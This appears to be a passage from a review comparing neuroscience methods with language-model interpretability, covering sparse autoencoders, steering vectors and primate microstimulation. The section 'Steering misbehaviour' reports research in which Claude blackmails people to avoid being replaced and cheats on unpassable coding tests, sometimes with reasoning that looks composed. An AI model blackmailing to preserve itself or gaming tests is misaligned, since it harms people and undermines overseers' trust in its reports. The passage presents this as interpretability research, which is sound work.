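The bias has at least two causes. One is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the activity. When researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not disappear. The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature through different intermediate steps. To work out whether exactly one of two switches is on, it can detect "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", or it can detect "at least one" and "both" and subtract the second result from the first. The two methods produce different patterns of activity, and a network that mixes such methods spreads the feature over many dimensions, so no single dimension stands out.

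Many analyses start with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most. In this network, the leading components separated the inputs clearly by the easy feature and hardly at all by the hard one. An experimenter who changed the easy feature and saw the behaviour change could correctly conclude that the network uses it, but still miss half of what the network does. Interventions can show that a network uses a feature only if someone has thought to test that feature. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of another.

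Lampinen and colleagues add an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, even though the encryption is designed to prevent anyone from reading them. Neither brains nor networks are likely to have developed anything like this encryption, but it shows that a system can use information that a linear decoder can't find. How far brains share the milder bias towards simple features is an open question.

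### Many sets of axes for the same activity

Even if researchers have shown that a network uses all the information in its three units, they still need to decide how to describe that information. So far, we have described each state by its danger, along d = (2, 1, 1), and its size, along s = (−1, 1, 1). All the states these two features can produce lie in a plane, and we could describe them with another pair of axes in that plane, such as e = (1, 0, 0) and f = (0, 1, 1). These are also at right angles, and their directions are those of d and s rotated by about 35 degrees.

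The state (5, 4, 4) can be written as 3d + s or as 5e + 4f. The new coordinates can be interpreted too. The first is twice the danger minus the size, so it is high for animals that are dangerous for their size, such as scorpions. The second is the danger plus the size, which we might call how imposing the animal is.

| State | Danger | Size | Dangerous for its size | Imposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
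| (5, 4, 4) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| (−1, 4, 4) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| (5, 7, 7) | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Linear decoders recover all four features perfectly, and either pair can be calculated from the other. The distances between the animals are also the same whichever pair we use, because the states haven't moved. So we can't tell from decoder accuracy or representational geometry whether the network "really" represents danger and size or the other two features.

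The formats can differ more than this and still allow decoding. The number 13 is 1101 in binary, meaning one eight, one four, no twos and one one. For the numbers from 0 to 15, a decoder can try to recover each binary digit by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the two decimal digits. It can get the eights digit right for all 16 numbers, because that digit is 1 exactly when ten times the tens digit plus the units digit is at least 8. At best, it gets the fours digit right for 14 numbers, and the twos and ones digits for 10 each. Guessing would get about 8 right for each digit.

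The decimal digits predict 50 of the 64 binary digits, even though a machine that stores numbers in binary contains no decimal digits. Similarly, when neuroscientists predict brain activity from ratings of how strongly words relate to sight, sound or movement, the prediction may succeed because the brain uses those features, or because it uses different ones that are systematically related to them.

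### Whether some axes are special

Decoding alone gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another, so the reason has to come from something else. If the robot's output depends only on danger, danger is a natural axis for that output. The physical units can also be special axes, as in parts of a network where each unit has its own nonlinear function.

Some of the best evidence that a brain has preferred axes comes from neurons that respond to faces. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) used a network that compresses pictures of faces into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the pictures from it. Its training encourages each number to control a separate property, such as age or gender. Single neurons in macaque IT cortex matched single numbers on this list more closely than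 they matched the features of competing models. We would have little reason to expect individual neurons to line up with one set of axes if the brain had no preferred axes.

This is good evidence about one set of neurons and one class of images, but it doesn't show that the rest of the brain works the same way. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, Rigotti and colleagues found neurons that mixed task variables in irregular ways. The face result also depends on which models the researchers compared, and another model might contain features that match the neurons better.

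In networks, the usual tool for finding natural axes is the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites an activity vector as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. The list is usually much longer than the activity vector, because the tool assumes that a network stores more features than it has units. Given an activity vector h, it calculates

z = σ(Wₑh + bₑ) and ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here z holds the strength of each feature, and the function σ prevents negative strengths and helps make most of them zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the active directions. Training adjusts the weights and the constants bₑ and b_d to bring ĥ close to h while keeping the number of active features small. Some designs penalise activity, and others keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero.

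Requiring that only a few features be active at once gives a reason to prefer one set of axes over a rotated one. If most animals were either dangerous or large but not both, describing them by danger and size would take about one active feature per animal, while the rotated pair would usually take two. Researchers hoped that preferring few active features would lead them to the features the network itself uses.

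### Blue squares and Einstein

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical list of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and made of features that don't divide into simpler ones.

To test whether a sparse autoencoder learns a complete set of features, Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on GPT-2 and moved features from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-2's activity, which showed that it had been missing information. Others made the reconstruction worse because the smaller autoencoder already had similar features, so the same information was counted twice. The researchers could then replace those similar features with the added ones.

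The features could also be divided. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small autoencoder can learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and it needs two active features to describe a blue square. A larger one can learn nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one active feature. Training favours the nine features because it rewards having few active, even though "blue square" is a combination. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found similar combinations in GPT-2. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

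The features therefore depend partly on the size of the list, which researchers choose. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They leave open whether canonical features exist.

### Lists that depend on the random seed

Even at a fixed size, sparse autoencoders do not always find the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only the random starting weights between runs. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, 42 per cent did. Some features found in only one run were still clearly interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. They conclude that a list of features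 is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and that researchers should not treat it as an inventory of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging account of the same problem. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature in one of them reappeared in the other 95. Two features counted as the same if their directions were within about 45 degrees of each other (a cosine of at least 0.7). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Slightly more than half of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about a tenth were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

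This figure is not directly comparable with Llama's 30 per cent, because Paulo and Belrose used a stricter matching rule and found that longer lists overlap less.

Gerasimov and colleagues also removed some features from the reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as word fragments and punctuation, while the stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

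The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the activity space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial system with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders had found the plane but divided it differently each time, just as we could describe the three-unit network with d and s or with e and f.

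The artificial system also shows that instability doesn't prove there are no true features to find. The experimenters had put the 20 features in the plane themselves, and the autoencoders still failed to identify them. Nobody knows the true features in GPT-2, so an unstable result there could mean that the network has no preferred axes in that region or that the autoencoders missed them.

A plausible interpretation doesn't show that a feature is real, either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but the remaining ones could still score highly on an automatic test of whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active. Researchers comparing features with a brain should therefore first check that the features reappear with a different random seed, and may do better to compare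 whole regions of the activity space.

### Reading brain scans with a network's features

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used features from Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, to describe responses in the human brain. Eight people had each listened to 200 varied sentences three times in a 7-tesla scanner, which produces finer images than an ordinary scanner. The researchers analyzed only the left hemisphere.

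For each sentence, Lepori and colleagues averaged the strengths of about 32,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. For each voxel, they fitted a regression that gave nonzero weights to only a handful of features, 18 on average in the first part of the study. They predicted the voxel's response to new sentences from those features and a measure of how surprising the words were. The predictions were about as accurate as those from the model's ordinary activity vectors, and people could inspect the features used to make them.

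The method's results matched some of what neuroscientists already believed. In voxels known to respond to sentences that are hard to process, surprise alone predicted the response, and adding Gemma's features did not significantly improve the prediction. The features were needed to predict the response of voxels known to respond to abstract sentences. In 156 of 160 such voxels, 20 from each person, a feature for scenery lowered the predicted response, and in 144 a feature for emotions and relationships raised it.

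Lepori and colleagues also examined voxels that responded reliably to language but fitted neither description. They found a group of 32 that responded to sentences about people, their actions and their relationships. A wider search found voxels with a similar profile in five of the eight participants. Of these 178 voxels, 143 lay in a part of the left temporoparietal junction that neuroscientists associate with thinking about other people's minds. This result is rather convincing because the search did not use anatomical location. However, the participants had not done a separate task to locate that region in their own brains, so Lepori and colleagues call the link suggestive.

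Lepori and colleagues' broadest claim is that brains and language models organise language along some of the same general features. Their evidence comes from an autoencoder that learns its list of features in stages, from features that capture general information to features that add detail. The first 128 features make up only 0.4 per cent of the list, but the predictions for the brain's language regions relied on them disproportionately.

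The evidence for shared content is fairly strong, since the same few features recurred across people, but the evidence for shared axes is weaker. Each voxel averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so fine distinctions may cancel out, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. Lampinen and colleagues' result suggests another explanation, that the simplest features dominate the activity of both systems, whatever else each computes.

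Lepori and colleagues argue that they need only an interpretable set of predictors, so doubts about whether sparse features have causal effects in a language model don't matter here. That is true if the aim is prediction. To show that the brain divides language up this way, researchers could repeat the analysis with autoencoders trained from different seeds and see whether the same features are selected. The general features might well be selected again, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features are active more often than unstable ones.

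### Steering networks with axes from brain recordings

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, borrowed in the other direction. The data came from 12 people who listened to 60 stories while sensors measured the magnetic fields produced by their brains. Andric built the axes in several steps:

1. Measure how closely the rhythms at different sensors keep in step with one another.
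2. Fit a model that predicts these patterns from how common each word is, its part of speech and how much it changes the activity vector of a GPT model.
3. Average the predicted patterns for each word to make an atlas of words.
4. Divide the atlas into 20 axes with a statistical method that looks for independent components.
5. Fit a linear map from the activity of a small language model to the axes, and use its weights for one axis as a steering vector.

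The clearest effect was on word frequency. Steering TinyLlama, a small open model, along one axis shifted the frequency of the words it produced by about 0.92 standard deviations and made the text slightly more fluent by a standard measure. Steering along a random direction had no effect. An axis separating grammatical words such as "the" from content words also had effects, generally smaller ones, in TinyLlama, GPT-2 and a small version of Qwen.

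But word frequency was one of the three inputs Andric used to build the atlas. When Andric left it out, the frequency axis almost disappeared, with a correlation of only 0.19 between the old axis and its closest match. Andric therefore calls the axis supervised, meaning that the researcher supplied the feature in advance. The axis for grammatical words has the same weakness, because parts of speech were also an input. The atlas consists of predicted patterns, so any difference between words in it must come from the three inputs. The brain recordings affect only how the model combines those inputs.

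Andric argues that the brain data still contributed something, because a steering vector from a text-only probe for word frequency shifted the model's word frequency in the wrong direction. But a simpler text-based method, subtracting the average activity for rare words from the average for common words, worked better than the brain axis and shifted frequency by 1.67 standard deviations. The resulting vector was almost at right angles to the brain-derived one, with a cosine of about 0.01. Since two nearly unrelated directions changed the same property of the text, steering successfully along one of them does not show that it is the model's own axis for word frequency. A better test of what the brain contributes would be to build the atlas from the measured patterns, without supplying word frequency, and see whether a frequency axis still emerges.

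## What happens when the states are changed

Changing a system's activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes too is the most direct test of whether the system uses the information that researchers decode from it. Neuroscientists did this in monkeys decades before anyone steered a language model. Experiments on brains and networks have produced some similar results and are open to some of the same objections.

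### Motion in a cloud of dots

The classic experiment was on the motion area V5, also called MT. Salzman, Britten and Newsome first reported it in 1990, and *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) also describes it. In the drifting-dots task, the monkeys reported with an eye movement which of two opposite directions some of the dots were moving in. The experimenters varied the percentage of dots that moved together, and the rest jumped about at random.

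In MT, neurons that prefer the same direction of motion lie together in columns, so an electric current can drive neurons that share a preference. The team looked for spots where the preferred direction stayed the same for at least 150 micrometres along the electrode's path. On half the trials, in random order, they passed a weak current (10 microamps, at 200 pulses per second) for as long as the dots were visible.

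In tests at 62 sites in three monkeys, electrical current significantly changed the animals' judgements of direction at 30 sites. At 29 of these, it pushed the judgements towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred.

The size of the effect can be expressed in dots. Let x be the percentage of dots moving together, counted as positive when they move in the neurons' preferred direction and negative when they move the other way. A logistic curve gives the probability that the monkey reports the preferred direction:

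P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + λI))

Here I is 1 when the current is on and 0 when it is off, and a, b and λ are constants fitted to the monkey's choices. Switching on the current adds λ to the exponent, which has the same effect as adding λ/b to x. In two of the experiments, λ/b was 7.7 and 20.1 per cent of the dots. These are large effects, since in one session a monkey needed only about 6 per cent of the dots to move together to answer correctly 82 per cent of the time.

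The current is unlikely to have worked by biasing the monkeys' eye movements, because the eye movements they had to make varied widely between experiments and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover. In one case, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, with opposite preferences, pushed the judgements in opposite directions.

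In later experiments from Newsome's laboratory, monkeys could report any direction instead of choosing between two. Neurons with widely different preferred directions could jointly influence the answer. This fits a distributed code, like the population vector in motor cortex, better than a code in which the most active group of neurons alone determines the answer.

### Faces in noise

In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) ran a similar experiment in IT cortex. Two macaques saw pictures, usually degraded by visual noise, for 54 milliseconds each and reported whether each one showed a face. The pictures without faces included human and animal bodies, so the monkeys couldn't succeed just by detecting living things.

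Afraz and colleagues measured how well the neurons at each site distinguished faces from other things:

d′ = (M_f − M_n) / √((σ_f² + σ_n²)/2)

M_f and M_n are the average responses to faces and non-faces, and σ_f² and σ_n² are the variances of those responses. The team counted a site as face-selective if d′ was above 1, meaning the two averages were more than about one standard deviation apart.

Stimulation shifted the monkeys' choices significantly towards "face" at 19 of the 31 face-selective sites. It did so at only one of the 55 other sites, and that site's d′ of 0.94 was just below the cut-off for face selectivity. It never shifted choices significantly towards "non-face".

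Each burst of current lasted 50 milliseconds. When it came 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, as the first visual signals reached IT cortex, more face-selective sites produced larger shifts towards "face" (r = 0.643). The correlation was not significant when the burst began with the picture, before IT cortex had responded. Stimulation had larger effects where neighbouring sites were also face-selective, presumably because the current drove more neurons with the same preference.

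The monkeys could give only two answers, so "face" may just have been the closer match to what they saw. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* reports that stimulating face-selective regions strongly distorted monkeys' perception of faces, but also affected their perception of some other objects, such as apples and cartoon houses. The neurons may therefore represent shapes that faces share with other objects, even though faces excite them most.

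### Pushing activity along a line

An electrode stimulates a whole cluster of neurons at once. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, instead used light to stimulate individually chosen neurons in mice. This let them compare the effects of pushing the population's activity in different directions.

In one study of a part of the hypothalamus that helps to control aggression, activity moved along a line in the space of activity vectors when a male mouse fought, and its position on the line tracked the intensity of the aggressive behaviour. The line appeared to be an attractor, meaning that activity returns to it after a disturbance but can rest at many points along it. Such a line could keep a mouse aggressive for longer than any single provocation lasts.

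Mice can't fight while their heads are held still under the microscope, so Vinograd and colleagues had each mouse watch other mice fight. In freely moving mice, they had found that about 70 per cent of the neurons contributing to the line were the same for watching and fighting. The team fitted a statistical model to each mouse's neural activity and identified a slow dimension, which ran along the line, and a faster one at right angles to it. After removing the other mice, they stimulated the five neurons that contributed most to the slow dimension, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

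In a simple model, pulses arrive every 20 seconds and each adds 1 to the activity, which then decays in proportion to e^(−t/τ). If τ is 100 seconds, 82 per cent of the first pulse remains when the second arrives, so three pulses produce peaks of 1, 1.82 and 2.49. If τ is 2 seconds, almost nothing remains by the next pulse and every peak is about 1.

The slow dimension behaved like the first case. The activity climbed with successive pulses, levelled off after the third, and settled further along the line than where it had started. Neurons that the light had not targeted showed the same build-up, so the build-up must depend at least partly on connections between neurons. The fast dimension behaved like the second case. Stimulating five of its neurons pushed the activity off the line, and it soon returned to about where it had been. If the team had already moved the activity along the line,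 it returned to the new position, not the original one.

These results are strong evidence that the line is a real feature of how this population works, because the fitted model had predicted which pushes would last. But the stimulation caused no obvious change in the mice's behaviour, so the experiment does not show that moving the activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive.

### Emotion vectors in a language model

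The closest counterpart in networks is an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in its activity that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding". They found a vector for each word as follows:

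1. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion.
2. The team ran the stories back through Claude and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token (a word or piece of a word), by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. For each emotion e, they averaged over its stories to get m_e, and subtracted the average for all emotions, m̄. This gave the vector v_e = m_e − m̄.
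4. They ran emotionally neutral text through Claude and found the main directions along which its activity varied. For each such direction u, of length one, they removed the overlap by subtracting (v_e·u)u from the emotion vector.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When the researchers changed only the dose in a message about taking the painkiller Tylenol, raising it to a dangerous level, Claude's activity increased along the "afraid" vector and decreased along the "calm" one.

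To test whether the vectors affect Claude's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose one from every possible pair, presented in both orders. They summarised the choices as Elo scores, where a larger gap between two activities means that Claude more strongly favours the higher-scoring one. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

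The team then measured how strongly each activity's description activated each emotion vector. Elo scores tended to be higher for activities with stronger "blissful" activation (r = 0.71) and lower for those with stronger "hostile" activation (r = −0.74).

These correlations don't show that the vectors affect Claude's choices, so the team steered Claude with 35 of the vectors. They added one vector at a time while Claude processed the descriptions of half the activities, and left the other half unsteered. Adding "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that would be chosen half the time would be chosen 77 per cent of the time after a gain of 212 points, and 15 per cent of the time after a loss of 303.

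Across the 35 vectors, the correlation between a vector's activation and Claude's preferences predicted how far steering with that vector shifted those preferences (r = 0.85). Afraz and colleagues found a similar relationship in monkeys, where a site's selectivity for faces predicted how much stimulating it biased the monkey towards "face". In both cases, activity recorded without intervention helped predict the effects of intervening.

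### The same vectors in Llama

They were not such a good guide in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model from Meta. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) followed the same procedure with the same number of stories and activities. The results that did not involve steering were similar. The vectors identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios that did not name it, and activation of the "hostile" vector correlated with Llama's preferences at r = −0.71.

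But steering had the opposite effect on average. The vectors associated with liking an activity lowered Llama's preference for the steered activities, and the correlation was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Only 3 of the 35 vectors shifted preferences in the expected direction.

Hong suggests that adding a positive emotion makes Llama avoid unpleasant and harmful activities so strongly that the average score of all the steered activities falls. In an earlier run with fewer kinds of activity and no explicitly unsafe ones, adding "grateful" raised the average score slightly, which offers some support for this explanation.

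The shifts were also tiny. Adding "content" lowered the scores by 4.6 points, and adding "hostile" raised them by 0.7. Hong attributes this to Llama's weaker preferences, since its Elo scores spanned about 690 points, compared with about 2,500 for Claude. But the narrower range explains only a 3.6-fold difference in the size of the shifts, and "blissful" had moved Claude's scores 46 times as far as "content" moved Llama's. Hong steered only one layer, while Sofroniew and colleagues steered a range of middle layers, so Hong's intervention may have been weaker. Until someone steers both models in the same way, it will be hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

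### Steering misbehaviour

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude during tests of misbehaviour. In one test, Claude plays an office assistant that learns the company will soon replace it and that it has information it could use for blackmail. In another, Claude has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but no legitimate solution can pass them all, so it must either admit failure or cheat.

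*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's open model Gemma4-31B, includes the blackmail test with 100 trials per condition. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model misbehaved. For Claude, the steering vector was 5 per cent as long as a typical activity vector, and the nominal strength was the same for Gemma.

| Steering | Claude, blackmail | Claude, cheating on one coding task | Gemma, blackmail |
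|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 | 86 |
| "Desperate" added | 72 | 100 | 89 |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66 | 100 | 91 |
| "Calm" added | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

The effects on Claude are very large. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the blackmail test used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the released model rarely behaves this way.

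Gemma's results point in the same direction but are much less convincing. With only 100 trials per condition, a gap as large as the one between 82 and 91 per cent would arise by chance about 6 per cent of the time even if steering did nothing. Gemma also blackmailed so often without steering that adding "desperate" could not have increased the rate much. Its emotion vectors resembled Claude's more closely than its steering results did. In both models, the vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was. The second largest difference roughly matched emotional intensity in Claude, but in Gemma it separated hostile emotions from peaceful ones.

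Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because Claude revealed the secret to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Adding "sad" reduced blackmail, as did adding "happy", so the effect of "desperate" can't be due only to its being unpleasant. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs, and subtracting them made it harsher.

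Steering did not always leave visible signs in Claude's written reasoning. When the researchers subtracted "calm" during the coding task, the reasoning contained outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", Claude cheated just as often, but its reasoning could look composed.

### How long a change lasts

In the mice, activity stayed further along the line after the stimulation stopped. Sofroniew and colleagues found no comparable lasting state in Claude. An emotion vector is active when its emotion is relevant to the text Claude is currently processing or about to write. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, the "afraid" vector is active during the frightening passages, whether or not anything else in the conversation is alarming.

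The team tried to find a lasting emotional state by training a new probe on conversations in which a speaker's emotion differed from the topic being discussed. The probe worked well on similar conversations outside its training set. On ordinary documents, though, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training conversations. Claude can still track a character's emotions over a long text because its transformer design lets it look up its own activity at earlier words, whereas the mouse's neurons have to maintain the state through continuing activity.

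Steering a brain and a neural network along an "emotional" direction doesn't show that they maintain emotional states in the same way. It also doesn't settle whether Claude's vectors have anything to do with human emotion.

### Using networks to control brains

Researchers can also change a brain's activity through the senses, using a network to find images or sentences that will have the desired effect. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) fitted a linear map from an image-recognition network to the responses of sites in V4, an area of the monkey's visual pathway. They then adjusted the pixels of an image until the network predicted the response they wanted. Images designed to excite one site as much as possible typically drove it about 40 per cent above its strongest response to a natural image. Exciting one site while keeping its neighbours quiet was harder, and they only partly succeeded.

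To apply the idea to language, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) recorded five people's brain responses to 1,000 sentences and fitted an encoding model based on a version of GPT-2. They used the model to search a large collection of text for sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the brain's language regions, then tested those sentences on new people. The sentences chosen to excite these regions produced a response about 86 per cent higher than the average for the original sentences, and those chosen to suppress them produced one about 98 per cent lower. The sentences that produced the strongest responses tended to be surprising and somewhat odd, while very ordinary ones produced little response.

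Testing an encoding model on new stimuli that should produce extreme responses is harder than testing it on more of the same material. A model that had learned only accidental correlations would probably fail. But successful control, like accurate prediction, doesn't establish that the model and the brain share a mechanism. It also doesn't show what the targeted neurons contribute to behaviour, because a new image changes activity throughout the visual system. An electrical current applied to visual area MT, by contrast, first changes activity in a small patch of neurons.

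In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches. They used networks whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex, which let them simulate current spreading from an electrode and predict its effect on object recognition. They then stimulated the corresponding sites in two macaques, and the predicted effects correlated strongly with the changes in the monkeys' choices. This is a harder test than predicting recordings because the network has to predict the effects of disturbing the activity, and Llama's emotion vectors show that an intervention may have effects that ordinary activity does not reveal.

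### States that never occur naturally

An intervention may put a system into a state that it would never reach by itself. In the three-unit network, for example, units 2 and 3 have the same value for every animal, so a current that raises only unit 2 creates such a state. The resulting behaviour may be weak evidence of how the system normally works.

Brains also keep to a limited range of patterns. In 2014, neuroscientists in Pittsburgh let monkeys move a computer cursor with the activity of neurons in their motor cortex. The neurons' usual patterns filled only a few of the available dimensions. The researchers then changed the rule that translated activity into cursor movement. The monkeys readily learned rules that relied on patterns within the usual dimensions, but over a few hours they had much more trouble with rules that required patterns outside them. When they did learn a new rule,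 they seemed to do it mainly by using familiar patterns for different movements.

The three-unit network shows why some rules would be hard to learn. Presenting different animals to the network would move a cursor controlled by the sum of units 2 and 3, but no animal would move a cursor controlled by the difference between them.

Electrical stimulation probably produces many unusual patterns, because it makes neighbouring neurons fire together at a rate the experimenter chooses. Vinograd and colleagues had more control, and checked that the neurons they stimulated became about as active as they had been while the mouse watched a fight. When they pushed the activity off the line, it returned without further intervention, though not every system will correct an unnatural state this well.

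Steering can also leave the natural range when the natural states lie on a curve. In a ring-shaped code, the direction of motion θ might correspond to the state (cos θ, sin θ), which always has length 1. A straight line from the state for 0 degrees, (1, 0), to the state for 90 degrees, (0, 1), passes through (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and so matches no direction of motion.

The problem occurs in language models too. Researchers at the AI company Goodfire gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers, and found that its states for lists with different averages lay on a curve. When they moved the states in a straight line from one average to another, the model's predictions also became more spread out. The spread stayed roughly the same, at least over part of the range, when they changed the average by moving the states along the curve.

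In the preference test, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude by adding vectors half as long as a typical activity vector. According to Hong, the natural activation of "blissful" ranged from about −0.02 to 0.04 across the 64 activities. If these values are cosines, as Hong takes them to be, adding half a typical length at right angles to the existing activity would raise the cosine to about 0.45 (0.5 divided by √1.25), more than ten times the highest natural value. The test therefore shows how Claude responds to a very strong "blissful" signal, but not how much ordinary variation in that signal affects its choices.

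The misbehaviour results in the table are better evidence about Claude's normal operation, because the steering was only a tenth as strong. They also show that subtracting "desperate" reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 per cent to zero, which suggests that activity along this direction was contributing to blackmail in the unsteered model.

### Compensation after damage

Removing part of a system is another way to test what that part does, but the rest of the system may adapt. Hu and colleagues discuss a zebra finch experiment by Otchy and colleagues (2015), in which singing recovered after permanent damage to a song area. Otchy and colleagues found that HVC, a second song area that receives signals from the first, accounted for the difference between temporary silencing and permanent damage. When they suddenly silenced the first area, activity in HVC became abnormal. After permanent damage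 to the first area, HVC readjusted within days, and the song recovered as it did so. They found a similar difference in rats, which lost a learned movement when the experimenters briefly inactivated the motor cortex but recovered it after permanent damage to the same area.

Temporary silencing can therefore make an area look more important for a skill than it is. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015) reports that Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of using light to control neurons, was not surprised by the discrepancy, because the brain changes on several timescales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of what is happening.

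Permanent damage can have the opposite effect and make an area look less important than it is. *Methods matter*, a guide to these techniques, describes two structures that can each trigger eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Animals that lose one have only temporary difficulty moving their eyes, but those that lose both have lasting problems. A researcher who removed one structure and tested the animal a few months later might conclude that the structure had nothing to do with eye movements.

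The results for MT are easier to interpret because Newsome and colleagues damaged the area as well as stimulating it. Destroying two or three square millimetres of MT made monkeys three to eight times less sensitive to motion in the affected part of the visual field, but did not impair their judgement of the orientation of stationary stripes. The monkeys recovered within a week. Another monkey recovered only partly after the team destroyed all of MT on one side. Other areas can apparently take over some, but not all, of MT's work.

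Behaviour can even recover while the underlying activity remains abnormal. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds in which experimenters had permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the originals. But single neurons in HVC still fired less than normal when the birds were not singing, and the area's electrical rhythms had changed. Evidently, somewhat different patterns of activity can produce the same song.

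When later components of a language model compensate for a deleted attention head, they do so immediately, without further training. Suppose a head contributes 3 to the model's output, and a later component that normally contributes nothing supplies 2 when the head is missing. Deleting the head then lowers the output by only 1, so its contribution looks a third of its actual size. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of compensation varies between inputs, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying every result by the same number.

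In neural networks, researchers can avoid this problem by holding the later components at their original values while they delete the head. In the example, the output would then fall by the full 3. Neuroscientists can rarely do anything similar, because they would have to keep all the downstream neurons firing as they had before.

### From an effect to a role

If changing some activity changes behaviour, that activity is causally relevant, but several accounts of its role may fit the same result. Hu and colleagues point out that experiments like that of Afraz and colleagues established that face-selective neurons are involved in perceiving faces, but did not show what those neurons compute or how later areas use it.

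The experiments on MT went further because they tested more specific predictions. If the neurons provide evidence about motion at a particular place, stimulating them should bias judgements about dots there towards the neurons' preferred direction, much as adding dots moving in that direction would. It should have little effect on judgements about dots elsewhere. Newsome and colleagues found this pattern, which a general bias towards one eye movement would not have produced. The researchers still did not know how the monkey's brain turned this evidence into a decision.

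The role of Claude's "desperate" vector is less clear. Adding it might make failure seem worse, or it might weaken whatever normally keeps Claude from cheating, and either could increase cheating. Researchers could test this by giving Claude a task where it could cheat but failing had no consequences. Adding the vector should have little effect on this task if it works by making failure seem worse, but should still increase cheating if it weakens the restraint.

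## What similarity scores measure, and how they mislead

Most claims that a network resembles the human brain rest on a similarity score rather than an intervention. The score summarises how similarly the two systems respond to the same stimuli. The two main ways to calculate it are encoding models, which measure how well the network's activity predicts the brain's, and RSA, which compares the distances between activity patterns in one system with those in the other.

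### Predicting a voxel

Suppose a person reads several hundred sentences in a scanner, and a language model processes the same sentences. To score the network on a single voxel, researchers take these steps:

1. For each sentence i, pair the voxel's response yᵢ with the activity vector xᵢ from one layer of the network.
2. Set some of the sentences aside for testing.
3. Using the other sentences, find the weights w that make the sum below as small as possible.
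4. Predict the voxel's response to each test sentence as w·x, and compare the predictions with the real responses.

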